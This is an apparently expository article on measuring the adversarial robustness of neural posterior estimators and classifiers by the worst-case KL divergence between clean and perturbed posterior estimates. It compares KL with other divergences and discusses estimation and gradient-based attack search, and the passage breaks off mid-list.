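# Measuring the adversarial robustness of probabilistic models by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between clean and perturbed posterior estimates

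## Posterior estimates, small changes to the input, and the KL divergence

A probabilistic model takes an input and returns a probability distribution instead of a single answer. For example, given a recording of a neuron's voltage, it may return a distribution over the cell properties that could have produced the recording. The adversarial robustness of such a model is the degree to which this distribution stays the same when the input is changed slightly, with the change chosen to do as much damage as possible. Researchers often quantify this by comparing the distributions for the original and altered inputs using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

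The distributions in question usually go by the name "posterior". Unfortunately the literature uses that word for three different objects.

### Three objects called a posterior

The oldest use comes from Bayesian statistics. Someone has data x and wants to know quantities θ that nobody can observe directly. The prior p(θ) describes how plausible each value of θ was before the data came in, and the likelihood p(x|θ) gives the probability of seeing x if θ were the true value. Bayes' rule combines them:

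p(θ|x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) only makes the result add up to one. The left-hand side is the exact posterior, a distribution over parameters given data.

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate the rule with a thrown ball. The unknown θ is the angle of the throw, and the data x is the distance the ball travelled. A tailwind and measurement error make the relation between the two noisy. The prior is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. A low throw and a high throw can both reach 13 metres, while a throw at an angle in between goes too far. If the ball lands at 13 metres, the posterior therefore has two peaks, which a single best guess for the angle would not convey.

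Work on image classifiers uses the word "posterior" differently. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a classifier's class probabilities p(y|x), where x is an image and y is its label. Here there is no θ to infer, and usually nobody has written down a prior. The network computes a score for each class, and its last layer turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, such as 0.9 for "panda" and 0.1 for "gibbon".

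*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) considers models that learn a distribution over their parameters from a training set and then predict an outcome y, such as the quality score of a wine, from new measurements x. Such a model averages its predictions over all the parameter values that the training set leaves plausible, which gives the posterior predictive distribution of y. Tampering with x changes this predictive distribution but not the posterior over the parameters, which depends only on the training set. In the ball example, however, the model infers θ from x itself, so tampering with x changes the posterior over θ directly.

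KL divergence applies to all three objects, and people have used it on each. But a divergence between two lists of class probabilities measures something different from a divergence between two distributions over a neuron's seven parameters, so it is useful to check which one a paper reports.

### Amortized inference and neural posterior estimation

Applying Bayes' rule can take a lot of computation. Classical methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the posterior by a long random walk, evaluate the likelihood many times and must start again for each new observation. The problem is harder for many scientific simulators, which can produce data for a given θ but provide no formula for the likelihood p(x|θ).

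Amortized inference does the heavy computation once, in advance. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) defines an amortized algorithm as one that, after it has run, can handle any observation without heavy computation. According to *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software library for such methods, neural posterior estimation (NPE) is the most widely adopted version for simulators.

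1. Draw many values of θ from the prior and run the simulator on each, which yields pairs (θ, x).
2. Build a neural network that takes x as input and outputs a distribution over θ. In the simplest case it outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve; more flexible networks, such as normalizing flows, can represent several peaks.
3. Adjust the network's weights φ to minimize the average, over the simulated pairs, of −ln q_φ(θ|x), where q_φ(θ|x) is the density that the network assigns to the θ that really produced x.

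The loss is lower when the network puts more density on the true parameters. The density has to integrate to one, so the network can't put a lot of it everywhere. If several values of θ can produce the same x, the network minimizes the loss by spreading the density among them in the right proportions. *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke, 2023) notes that a sufficiently flexible network reaches the minimum only when its output equals the exact posterior for every x that the simulator can produce. Real networks have finite size and training data, so they fall short of this minimum and return a posterior estimate, q(θ|x), which may or may not be close to p(θ|x).

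For the ball, Deistler and colleagues simulated 1,000 throws, trained a normalizing flow on them, and fed it distances of 13, 15 and 16 metres. Each distance required one forward pass (one run of the input through the network) and no further simulation. *GenSBI* reports that such a pass typically takes milliseconds. This speed makes it practical to test the model on thousands of inputs, which any average measure of robustness requires.

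The price is that inference now goes through a neural network, and neural networks have a well-known weakness.

### Adversarial perturbations and the tolerance

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by changing a real one very slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces such attacks to work from 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. In 2013 two groups, around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found that following the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input is an effective way to construct adversarial examples.

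*Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports the standard example, in which a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change that no human eye could detect, the classifier labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple account of how small changes to the input can have a large effect. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts each pixel by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, changes the sum by εmn. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and an ε of 0.007, the sum changes by 7. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. A model can therefore be robust to noise but vulnerable to a carefully chosen perturbation, and a test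 with noise alone would miss the problem.

Any statement about robustness must therefore specify how large a change it allows. Let the clean input be x, the perturbation δ and the perturbed input x + δ. The tolerance ε is the largest allowed size of δ, measured by a norm. The max norm is the largest change to any single entry of x, while the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbed inputs within the tolerance form a ball around x, and an attack searches this ball for the input that changes the output most. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this search as a maximization problem.

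For images, Goodfellow and colleagues base the tolerance ε on the precision of the data. A picture with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Scientific data come in many different units, so Gloeckler and colleagues set ε relative to how much the simulated data vary, from 0.1 to 2 times their average standard deviation. For their simulator of a firing neuron, which outputs 200 voltage readings, the smallest tolerance is a Euclidean length of 1.83 millivolts. Spread evenly over the readings, that is about 0.13 millivolts each, close to the noise (standard deviation 0.1) that the simulator adds. The largest tolerance allows about 2.6 millivolts per reading, which is much harder to attribute to measurement error.

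### Why nobody can count flipped labels here

The obvious way to test an attack on a classifier is to run it on, say, a thousand images and report the percentage whose most probable label changed.

A posterior over a continuous quantity has no labels to flip. The distribution over throwing angles shifts a little whenever the measured distance does, and it should, because a different distance is different evidence. Practically every perturbation therefore changes the output, including harmless ones. Arce and colleagues see the same difficulty in regression, which predicts continuous outcomes, and suggest that its lack of clear decision boundaries is probably why most research on attacks has focused on classification.

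Comparing only a summary of the posterior estimate, such as its mean, can miss large changes. Gloeckler and colleagues allow for such a comparison, and some applications may use only the mean. But suppose the estimate for the ball has equal peaks at 25 and 65 degrees, and an attack turns it into a single peak at 45. The mean is still 45 degrees, yet the attacked estimate favours angles that the clean one had ruled out. Detecting this change requires comparing the whole distributions.

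Even for classifiers, counting label flips is a crude measure of robustness. If an attack changes the class probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the predicted label stays the same, but the change would matter to a doctor or an insurer who relies on the probabilities.

### The KL divergence

The KL divergence D(P||Q) compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes. In words: draw an outcome from P, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under P than under Q, and average over many draws. For a list of discrete outcomes i, the definition that Hazewinkel, in *Kullback-Leibler information*, gives amounts to

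D(P||Q) = Σᵢ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

and for densities an integral replaces the sum:

D(P||Q) = ∫ P(θ) ln [P(θ) / Q(θ)] dθ

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when P and Q are the same distribution and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so users have to choose a direction. The forward KL puts the clean estimate first.

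Take the class probabilities from above, with P = (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image and Q = (0.6, 0.4) for the perturbed one:

D(P||Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats

The second term is negative because the second class became more probable. The first term is larger in magnitude, so the sum is positive, as it always is when the two distributions differ.

For bell curves (Gaussians) the integral has a closed form. If P has mean μ_P and standard deviation σ_P, and Q has μ_Q and σ_Q, then

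D(P||Q) = ½ [ σ_P²/σ_Q² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²/σ_Q² − 1 + ln(σ_Q²/σ_P²) ]

*Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the general version for d dimensions, where vectors of means μ and covariance matrices Σ take the place of the single numbers:

D(P||Q) = ½ [ tr(Σ_Q⁻¹Σ_P) + (μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀ Σ_Q⁻¹ (μ_Q − μ_P) − d + ln(det Σ_Q / det Σ_P) ]

Suppose a perturbation moves the estimate from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, to N(0.5, 1). The standard deviations are equal, so the terms in σ cancel and the divergence is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 nats. The definition gives the same answer. The log ratio of the two densities at θ is 0.125 − 0.5θ, and θ has mean zero under the clean estimate, so the expected log ratio is 0.125. The divergence is also positive when only the standard deviation changes. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.5, the divergence is ½(4 − 1 − ln 4) ≈ 0.81 nats.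 The attack has made the model more confident without any new evidence, and the divergence is larger than for the shift of half a standard deviation.

The NPE training loss already contains a KL divergence. The average of −ln q(θ|x) over simulated data equals the average of D(p(θ|x)||q(θ|x)), the divergence between the exact posterior and the estimate, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network's weights. Training therefore pushes the estimate towards the exact posterior, but only on average over the inputs that the simulator typically produces. A network can do very well on that average and still be badly wrong in small regions of input space, which adversarial attacks search for.

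### The score

Everything is now in place to define the measure. For one clean input x, the worst-case KL is the largest forward KL that any perturbation within the tolerance can cause:

K(x, ε) = max D(q(θ|x) || q(θ|x + δ)) over all δ with ||δ|| ≤ ε

The attack of Gloeckler and colleagues tries to find this worst-case KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues pose the same kind of problem for classifiers, with the label y in place of θ, and approximate the divergence by the Fisher information. In the attack of Arce and colleagues, the attacker chooses a specific false distribution and looks for the perturbation that brings the prediction as close to it as possible in KL divergence. This suits a winery that wants a rating agency to believe a specific quality score. The worst-case KL divergence measures how far the output can move when the attacker has no such target.

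The score of a model is the average of the worst-case KL over N test inputs that played no part in training:

score(ε) = (1/N) [K(x₁, ε) + … + K(x_N, ε)]

Gloeckler and colleagues used 10,000 such inputs for each of their benchmark simulators. The formula contains neither the true parameters nor the exact posterior, so anyone who can run the model can attempt the measurement.

For a simple model, the score can be computed without a search. If the input is a single number x, the model returns N(x, 1), and the tolerance is 0.5, an attacker does the most damage by moving x by the full 0.5 in either direction. This moves the mean by 0.5, so the score is 0.125 nats, as before, for every x. A model that returns N(2x, 1) is twice as sensitive, so the same perturbation moves its mean by 1 and the score is 0.5 nats.

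## Choosing the divergence and its direction

The worst-case KL measures the forward KL divergence between the clean and perturbed estimates, but an attack could maximize some other measure of difference. The arguments for KL are that it compares whole distributions, does not depend on the units of θ, matches the loss that NPE minimizes in training, and takes a simple form when the change is small. Only the argument about the loss is specific to KL, and it supports only the forward direction, while the other three hold for a whole family of divergences.

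### Sensitivity analysis before neural networks

Long before adversarial attacks on neural networks, statisticians compared posteriors by KL divergence to learn how far a Bayesian conclusion depended on assumptions, such as the prior, that the analyst had chosen partly for convenience. *Local Prior Influence* (McCulloch, 1986) proposed changing the prior slightly and computing two KL divergences, one between the old and new priors and one between the resulting posteriors. If the second is much larger than the first, the conclusion depends on a choice that the analyst could hardly have made with confidence. McCulloch took the use of KL from Johnson and Geisser, who had used it to compare predictive distributions in 1982.

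In one of his examples, five observations from an exponential distribution averaged 5, while the prior implied values around a third. For the most damaging small change to the prior, the divergence between the posteriors was 23 times the divergence between the priors.

McCulloch defended KL only as a reasonable all-purpose measure, useful because an investigator's real concerns might call for a different measure that "may be difficult to determine".

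*On the overall sensitivity of the posterior distribution to its inputs* (Clarke and Gustafson, 1998) extends a 1989 version of McCulloch's method from the prior to all three inputs of a Bayesian analysis: the prior, the model and the data. Clarke and Gustafson looked for the joint change of a given small total size that moves the posterior furthest in KL divergence. If the prior and the model stay fixed, this is nearly the attack on NPE, except that the target is an exact posterior instead of a network's estimate.

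In one example, Clarke and Gustafson simulated 20 observations from the model that their analysis assumed. The divergence between the posteriors grew at most 1.80 times as fast as the size of the change in the inputs with the first five observations, 4.92 times with ten, and 12.42 times with all twenty. The data's share of the most damaging change rose from 73% to 99%. So even an exact posterior under a correct model becomes more sensitive to tampering as data accumulate, because it narrows and the same shift then produces a larger divergence. The percentages are less reliable than the trend because they depend on a measure of the size of a change in the data that Clarke and Gustafson had to invent, and which they call "somewhat ad hoc".

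*Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) still describes the KL divergence as the typical way to summarize how a posterior responds to a changed assumption.

### What the arguments for KL establish

KL compares whole distributions, so it can detect the merging peaks in the ball example, but total variation and the other measures below can also detect them.

The independence from units is more useful. If we express θ in millivolts instead of volts, both densities become 1,000 times smaller, so their ratio and the average logarithm of that ratio stay the same. The same holds if we replace θ by its logarithm. McCulloch gives the general reason. If we divide the parameter space into fine enough pieces, the KL divergence between the probabilities that the two densities assign to the pieces comes as close as desired to the full divergence. Changing the units relabels the pieces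 without altering their probabilities.

In Gloeckler and colleagues' posterior plots for their neuron simulator, one parameter runs from 34 to 100 and another from 0.8 to 1.3, so a measure that depended on the units would mostly reflect changes in the first.

KL shares this property with all f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define

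D_f(P||Q) = Σᵢ Q(i) f(P(i)/Q(i))

The function f(r) = r ln r gives the KL divergence, f(r) = |r − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, and f(r) = (√r − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance. The formula contains only probabilities and their ratios, so units cannot affect it.

KL is also not unique in having a simple form for small changes. Plummer shows that when two distributions are close, every f-divergence with a smooth f is approximately the same quadratic expression times a constant, f″(1)/2. According to *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024), the constant is 1/2 for KL and 1/4 for the squared Hellinger distance. When the estimate moves from N(0, 1) to N(0.5, 1), the KL divergence is 0.125 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0615, close to half. Total variation is the exception. Because |r − 1| has a corner at r = 1, total variation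 grows in proportion to a small shift rather than to its square.

For small tolerances, replacing KL with another smooth f-divergence multiplies every score by the same constant, so the ranking of models does not change. The direction of the divergence also stops mattering, which is why Clarke and Gustafson call the question of asymmetry "moot". *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) notes the same local symmetry for all smooth f-divergences.

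The argument from the training loss does single out KL. Write the forward KL as a difference of two averages, both over parameters θ drawn from the clean estimate q(θ|x):

D(q(θ|x) || q(θ|x + δ)) = E[−ln q(θ|x + δ)] − E[−ln q(θ|x)]

The second average is the NPE loss without tampering, and the first is the loss when the network receives the perturbed input. The forward KL is therefore how much the attack raises the loss. Drawing θ from the clean estimate in both terms makes sense, because an attacker who alters a recording does not alter the neuron. McCulloch similarly reads the divergence as the penalty for predicting with Q when P is the more accurate description.

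This reading assumes that the clean estimate is accurate, which computing the score does not verify. It also assumes a logarithmic loss. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), a review, describes networks trained with other losses, for which the same argument would lead to a different divergence.

### What the direction changes

For larger changes the two directions can differ enormously. Let the clean estimate be N(0, 1) and the perturbed estimate N(0, 0.01). The attack has left the mean in place and made the standard deviation ten times smaller. The Gaussian formula gives

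forward KL = ½(100 − 1 − ln 100) ≈ 47.2 nats

reverse KL = ½(0.01 − 1 + ln 100) ≈ 1.8 nats

The forward KL averages over the clean estimate, and most draws from N(0, 1) land where the perturbed estimate has almost no density. The reverse KL averages over the perturbed estimate, whose draws land near zero, where the clean estimate has high density. If the attack widens the estimate tenfold instead, the two values are swapped.

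In the next case, the forward KL is the smaller of the two. Suppose the attack moves 1% of the probability mass to N(1000, 1) and leaves the rest in place. The mean of the estimate moves from 0 to 10, which is ten of the original standard deviations. But wherever the clean density is noticeable, the perturbed density is still 99% as high, so the forward KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The reverse KL also averages over the displaced mass, where the log ratio is around 1000²/2 = 500,000, so it is about 1% of that, or 5,000 nats.

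More generally, if an attack moves a fraction w of the mass to a region that the clean estimate practically rules out, the forward KL is −ln(1 − w), no matter how far away the region is. Moving half the mass gives 0.69 nats, and moving 90% gives 2.3.

In the ball example, suppose the clean estimate has equal peaks at 25 and 65 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the attack deletes the one at 65. The forward KL is then 99.3 nats and the reverse KL is 0.69 nats. If the clean estimate instead has only the peak at 25 and the attack adds an equally large false peak at 65, the two values swap.

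The forward KL is a good choice when the main concern is overconfidence, meaning an estimate that excludes parameters the clean data supported. In scientific inference that is often the worse error, since it can lead a researcher to reject the true parameters. But a low forward KL is weak evidence that an attack can't create false peaks. Someone who needs that assurance should also report the reverse KL, ideally from an attack that maximizes it.

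### Infinite values and the missing triangle inequality

The KL divergence can also be infinite. Gibbs and Su state the usual convention that an outcome with positive probability under P and zero probability under Q contributes infinity to D(P||Q). For example, if the clean estimate is uniform between 0 and 1 and the perturbed one is uniform between 0.01 and 1.01, they share 99% of their mass, but the divergence is infinite in both directions because each puts 1% of its mass where the other has none. One such case among 10,000 test inputs makes the average score infinite.

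Gaussian estimates have positive density everywhere, and a classifier's last layer gives every class a positive probability unless a tiny one is rounded down to zero. The divergence is therefore finite for these models, but it can be so large for a few inputs that they dominate the average.

The problem is worse when θ is a whole function, such as the conductivity of a layer of rock at every point. Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, points out that distributions over functions tend to be mutually singular, meaning each puts all its mass where the other has none. Even two Gaussian priors from a standard family that differ only in overall scale are mutually singular. KL, total variation and Hellinger all take their maximum value for such a pair, whether the change in scale is small or large. Sprungk recommends the Wasserstein distance for this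 setting.

The KL divergence isn't a distance in the mathematical sense because it is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, the divergence from N(0, 1) to N(0.5, 1) is 0.125 nats, and from there to N(1, 1) another 0.125, but the direct divergence from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1) is 0.5, twice the sum. Adding up the divergences for a series of small perturbations therefore doesn't bound the effect of a large one. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which Sprungk mentions as a true metric based on KL, does satisfy the triangle inequality. It compares each distribution with the equal mixture of the two, averages the two KL divergences and takes the square root. It is also symmetric and always finite.

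### The alternatives on the same examples

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q assign to the same event. The Hellinger distance is the square root of ∫(√P − √Q)² dθ. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works through a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two parameter values are. If θ and θ′ are independent draws from P, and φ and φ′ are independent draws from Q, then

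MMD² = E[k(θ, θ′)] + E[k(φ, φ′)] − 2E[k(θ, φ)]

A common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/2ℓ²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as a and b move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how fast it falls.

The table compares a clean estimate of N(0, 1) with three perturbed ones, using ℓ = 1 for the MMD.

| Measure | Mean shifts: N(0.5, 1) | Spread shrinks: N(0, 0.01) | 1% of mass moves to N(1000, 1) | Largest possible value |
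|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.125 | 47.2 | 0.01 | none |
| Reverse KL | 0.125 | 1.8 | 5,000 | none |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Hellinger | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Wasserstein | 0.50 | 0.72 | 10 | none |
| MMD | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.41 |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. A value of 0.01 means that no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point. But total variation does not depend on how far the probability mass moves, and it stays at 1 once the distributions no longer overlap. Hellinger distance behaves similarly, and the two bound each other.

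KL bounds them both from above. By Pinsker's inequality, which Sprungk quotes, twice the squared total variation is at most the KL divergence. A forward KL of 0.01 therefore guarantees that no event's probability has changed by more than about 0.07. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL, since the last example has a total variation of 0.01 and a reverse KL of 5,000.

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) adds that if two densities are close in total variation or Hellinger distance, the expectations computed from them are close too. For total variation, this is guaranteed only for bounded quantities, such as a probability. The mean of an unbounded θ can still move by 10 even when the total variation distance is small.

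The Wasserstein distance reflects that movement. Gibbs and Su cite an extreme case in which a fraction 1/n of the mass moves a distance n. As n grows, the total variation falls to zero while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. But the Wasserstein distance detects overconfidence poorly. If the perturbed variance shrinks further, from 0.01 to 0.0001, the Wasserstein distance rises only from 0.72 to 0.79, while the forward KL rises from 47 to about 4,995. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the units, so using it with several parameters requires deciding, for example, how many millivolts count as much as one millisecond.

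MMD requires a similar choice of length scale. With ℓ = 1, MMD is the same whether the displaced 1% lands at 10 or at 1,000. This is useful when fitting models to contaminated data, because a few extreme observations then have little influence. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) use MMD for this reason in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*. They adjust the summary of an observation before passing it to a trained network, so that the data the summary predicts match the observed data in MMD. The 2025 review also calls KL "not robust" and lists MMD among the robust losses. Both papers are about fitting, where ignoring outliers helps, but a measure that hardly changes is a drawback when the aim is to find damage.

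Researchers can also use different measures for the input and the output. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, train NPE against the worst data distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the simulated one, then use KL-based metrics to judge whether the posteriors are overconfident. Wasserstein distance is awkward for θ because it depends on units, but this matters less for the data, where perturbations have a natural size in the data's own units.

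### Does the choice matter in experiments?

*Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares three f-divergences as training penalties for the language model BERT. Each penalty measures the difference between the model's class probabilities for a clean text and for the same text after a small perturbation of its numerical representation, chosen to make that difference as large as possible. The paper tests the trained models on ordinary examples, texts from other domains, and questions other researchers wrote to mislead such models.

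Jensen–Shannon gave the largest average gain over standard training on ordinary examples, at 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 for squared Hellinger and 1.4 for KL. The order reversed on the misleading questions, where KL gained 6.8 points, squared Hellinger 5.1 and Jensen–Shannon 4.4. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an asymmetric divergence may be better at keeping a model from learning superficial cues.

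That explanation is doubtful. Cheng and colleagues fixed each word piece's perturbation length at 0.001, and for changes this small the three penalties should be nearly proportional. Jensen–Shannon is then about a quarter of KL, so the same weight gives a weaker penalty. They tuned the weight, but only among 1, 4 and 10. Most of KL's lead over squared Hellinger comes from a single test set, on which KL scored 67.7% and squared Hellinger 63.2%. On the other two, the gap was half a point or less.

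Gloeckler and colleagues compared attacks that maximized the forward KL with attacks that maximized the reverse KL, across their six benchmark simulators and several types of density estimator. Neither had a clear advantage. The results differed only at larger tolerances, as the local symmetry predicts, and each attack tended to find examples that were worse under the divergence it maximized. A low score under one direction therefore does not rule out a damaging perturbation that an attack using the other would have found.

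They also tried an attack that maximizes −ln q(θ*|x + δ), the loss on the true parameters θ* that produced the data. The forward KL attack maximizes the same loss averaged over parameters drawn from the clean estimate. Using a single value instead has two drawbacks. The attacker has to know the true parameters, which is possible only for simulated data, and lowering the density at one good parameter value may not lower it at the others. The attack had a strong effect on expected coverage, but this was almost inevitable, because coverage measures how often the true parameters fall inside the estimate's high-density regions and the attack pushes them out.

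The MMD attack was about as damaging as the KL attacks on some simulators but much weaker on others, including a predator–prey model (Lotka–Volterra) and an epidemic model (SIR). Gloeckler and colleagues suspect that the kernel is the cause. They used an RBF kernel and estimated the MMD from ten samples. If the length scale is too small, nearly all pairs of samples are too far apart for the kernel to be much above zero, and moving them slightly barely changes the MMD. The gradient is then almost zero, so the attack can't use it to find a more damaging perturbation.

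The squared MMD flattens quickly as two Gaussians move apart. Between N(0, 1) and N(m, 1), with ℓ = 1, it is 1.155 × (1 − exp(−m²/6)), which has a slope of 0.33 at m = 1 but only 0.0000002 at m = 10. The KL divergence is m²/2, with a slope of 10 at m = 10, so an attack that maximizes KL still gains from pushing the estimates further apart.

This fits the results on the epidemic model, where the effect of the MMD attack levelled off at larger tolerances while the KL attacks produced ever larger values. Part of that difference arises because MMD with this kernel has a maximum and KL does not. Gloeckler and colleagues did not report a test with other length scales, so their result is evidence against this particular kernel more than against MMD in general. MMD also has the practical advantage of needing only samples from the estimate, so it works for models that can generate parameter values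 but cannot compute their density. Estimating KL from samples in the usual way requires both densities.

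## Estimating the divergence and finding the worst perturbation

The worst-case KL divergence is the maximum over all perturbations within the tolerance, and for most models nobody can calculate it exactly. Researchers decide which perturbations to allow, estimate the divergence for a given one, and follow the gradient of that estimate towards perturbations that increase the divergence. A poor search can make a fragile model look robust, so researchers also need to check the search.

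### Choosing the allowed perturbations

The choice of norm can matter as much as the tolerance. In Bayesian linear regression, the mean prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Arce and colleagues show that under the Euclidean norm, an attacker can shift this mean by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Under the max norm, the limit is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 100 weights of 0.1 each, the largest shift is ε under the Euclidean norm and 10ε under the max norm. If the predictive variance stays the same, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so the max-norm score is 100 times the Euclidean score.

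The norm also affects how an attacker spreads the change across the inputs. Arce and colleagues attacked a neural network that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements, each scaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1. With a Euclidean limit of 0.3, the attack changed all 11. When they limited the sum of the absolute changes to 0.3, the attack changed only six, and one accounted for more than half of the total change. A limit on the sum suits an attacker who can tamper with only a few measurements.

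Gloeckler and colleagues express the tolerance as a multiple of the average standard deviation of the simulated data but apply it to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so equal tolerances are not equally strict on simulators with different numbers of readings. A tolerance of 0.1, spread evenly, allows a change of 0.007 standard deviations in each of the neuron simulator's 200 voltage readings and 0.014 in each of the epidemic simulator's 50 readings. If the entries of x have different units, it also makes sense to divide each by its own standard deviation first, since otherwise the units determine which entries the attacker can change most.

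A perturbation can be small and still produce an impossible input, such as a negative number of infections. Gloeckler and colleagues guard against this by clamping each perturbed input to the smallest and largest values in the test set. This restriction is weak. In one of their epidemic examples, every value is within range, but infections rise again after almost reaching zero, which the simulator can't produce.

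An attacker might delete or duplicate some of the observations in a data set. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) limits the total number of deletions and added copies, as well as the number of copies of any one observation. Its attacker tries to minimize the KL divergence between the posterior and a chosen false one. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) keeps these limits but replaces KL with MMD, because an attacker who uses KL has to specify the entire false posterior.

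### One outlier of any size

Much of the statistical work on robustness instead lets one observation take any value and keeps the others fixed. This models a typing error or a broken sensor better than it models an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

Suppose we estimate a mean from 100 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior. The posterior is a Gaussian centered on their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. A perturbation of Euclidean length 1, spread evenly, moves every measurement and the average by 0.1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Moving only one measurement by 1 shifts the average by 0.01 and gives 0.005 nats. Moving it by 100 gives 50 nats, and the divergence grows without limit as the measurement moves further.

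Statisticians study this with posterior influence functions. According to *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), Ghosh and Basu derived the first one in 2016. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, use two definitions:

- Mix a small fraction r of observations with the value c into the data, and take the derivative of the posterior density at θ with respect to r, at r = 0. The posterior is robust if this derivative is bounded over all θ and c.
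- Replace one observation with c, and take the forward KL from the original posterior to the new one. The posterior is robust if this divergence is bounded over all c.

Bharti and colleagues prove that neural likelihood estimation, which trains a network to approximate the likelihood instead of the posterior, is not robust under the derivative-based definition. Their method gives less weight to observations far from most of the data, and they prove that one version of it satisfies the KL definition, which the ordinary posterior for the mean of 100 measurements does not satisfy. However, a method can satisfy the KL definition with a bound as large as 50 nats.

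Khoo and colleagues combine the two ideas and prove that, for their method, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to r is finite at r = 0. This guarantee is weak because the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at r = 0, so its derivative there is zero whenever the posterior changes smoothly with r. They acknowledge that a bound on the density at every θ would be a stronger result.

Robustness to infinite outliers is also a poor guide to robustness to moderate ones. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) studies models that predict counts, such as the number of polar bears in an area, from explanatory variables. It proves that for a standard class of these models, an infinitely large value of an explanatory variable collapses the posterior of its coefficient to a spike at zero. When the outliers are moderate, the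 same models are still much more robust than the basic Poisson model, as measured by the KL divergence between the posteriors with and without the outliers.

### Estimating the KL divergence for one perturbation

If the model returns class probabilities or a Gaussian, the KL divergence has a closed form. For a more flexible estimate, such as a normalizing flow, we can draw M parameter values θ₁, …, θ_M from the clean estimate and average the differences in log density:

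D(q(θ|x) || q(θ|x + δ)) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ [ln q(θₘ|x) − ln q(θₘ|x + δ)]

The sample average of the log-density difference is correct in expectation but can be very noisy. For a shift from N(0, 1) to N(0.5, 1), the true divergence is 0.125 nats and the log-density difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. With five samples, the standard error is 0.22, so about 29% of the estimates are negative, even though a KL divergence cannot be. With 256 samples, the standard error falls to 0.03.

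Regions that are rarely sampled cause a worse problem. In the ball example, suppose the clean estimate puts 99% of its mass in a peak at 25 degrees and 1% in a peak at 65, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the attack deletes the smaller peak. The true forward KL is 1.94 nats, almost all of it from the smaller peak. With five samples, there is a 95% chance that none come from that peak, in which case the estimate is −0.01. With 256 samples, the chance is still 8%.

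The forward KL is easier to differentiate with respect to δ because its samples come from the clean estimate and can stay fixed as δ changes. The gradient is then the average of −∇ ln q(θₘ|x + δ) over the samples, which standard software computes by backpropagation. For the reverse KL, the samples come from the perturbed estimate, so they change with δ and the gradient has to account for this. This is usually done with the reparameterization trick, which writes each sample as a function of the input and fixed random noise. For a Gaussian, θ = μ(x + δ) + σ(x + δ)z, with z drawn once from N(0, 1).

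A search that keeps the same few samples throughout can find a perturbation that lowers the density at those points but has little effect elsewhere. The final estimate should therefore use new samples.

### Searching by gradient ascent

The usual search is projected gradient ascent:

1. Start from a small random perturbation δ.
2. Estimate the KL divergence and its gradient with respect to δ.
3. Move δ a short step along the gradient.
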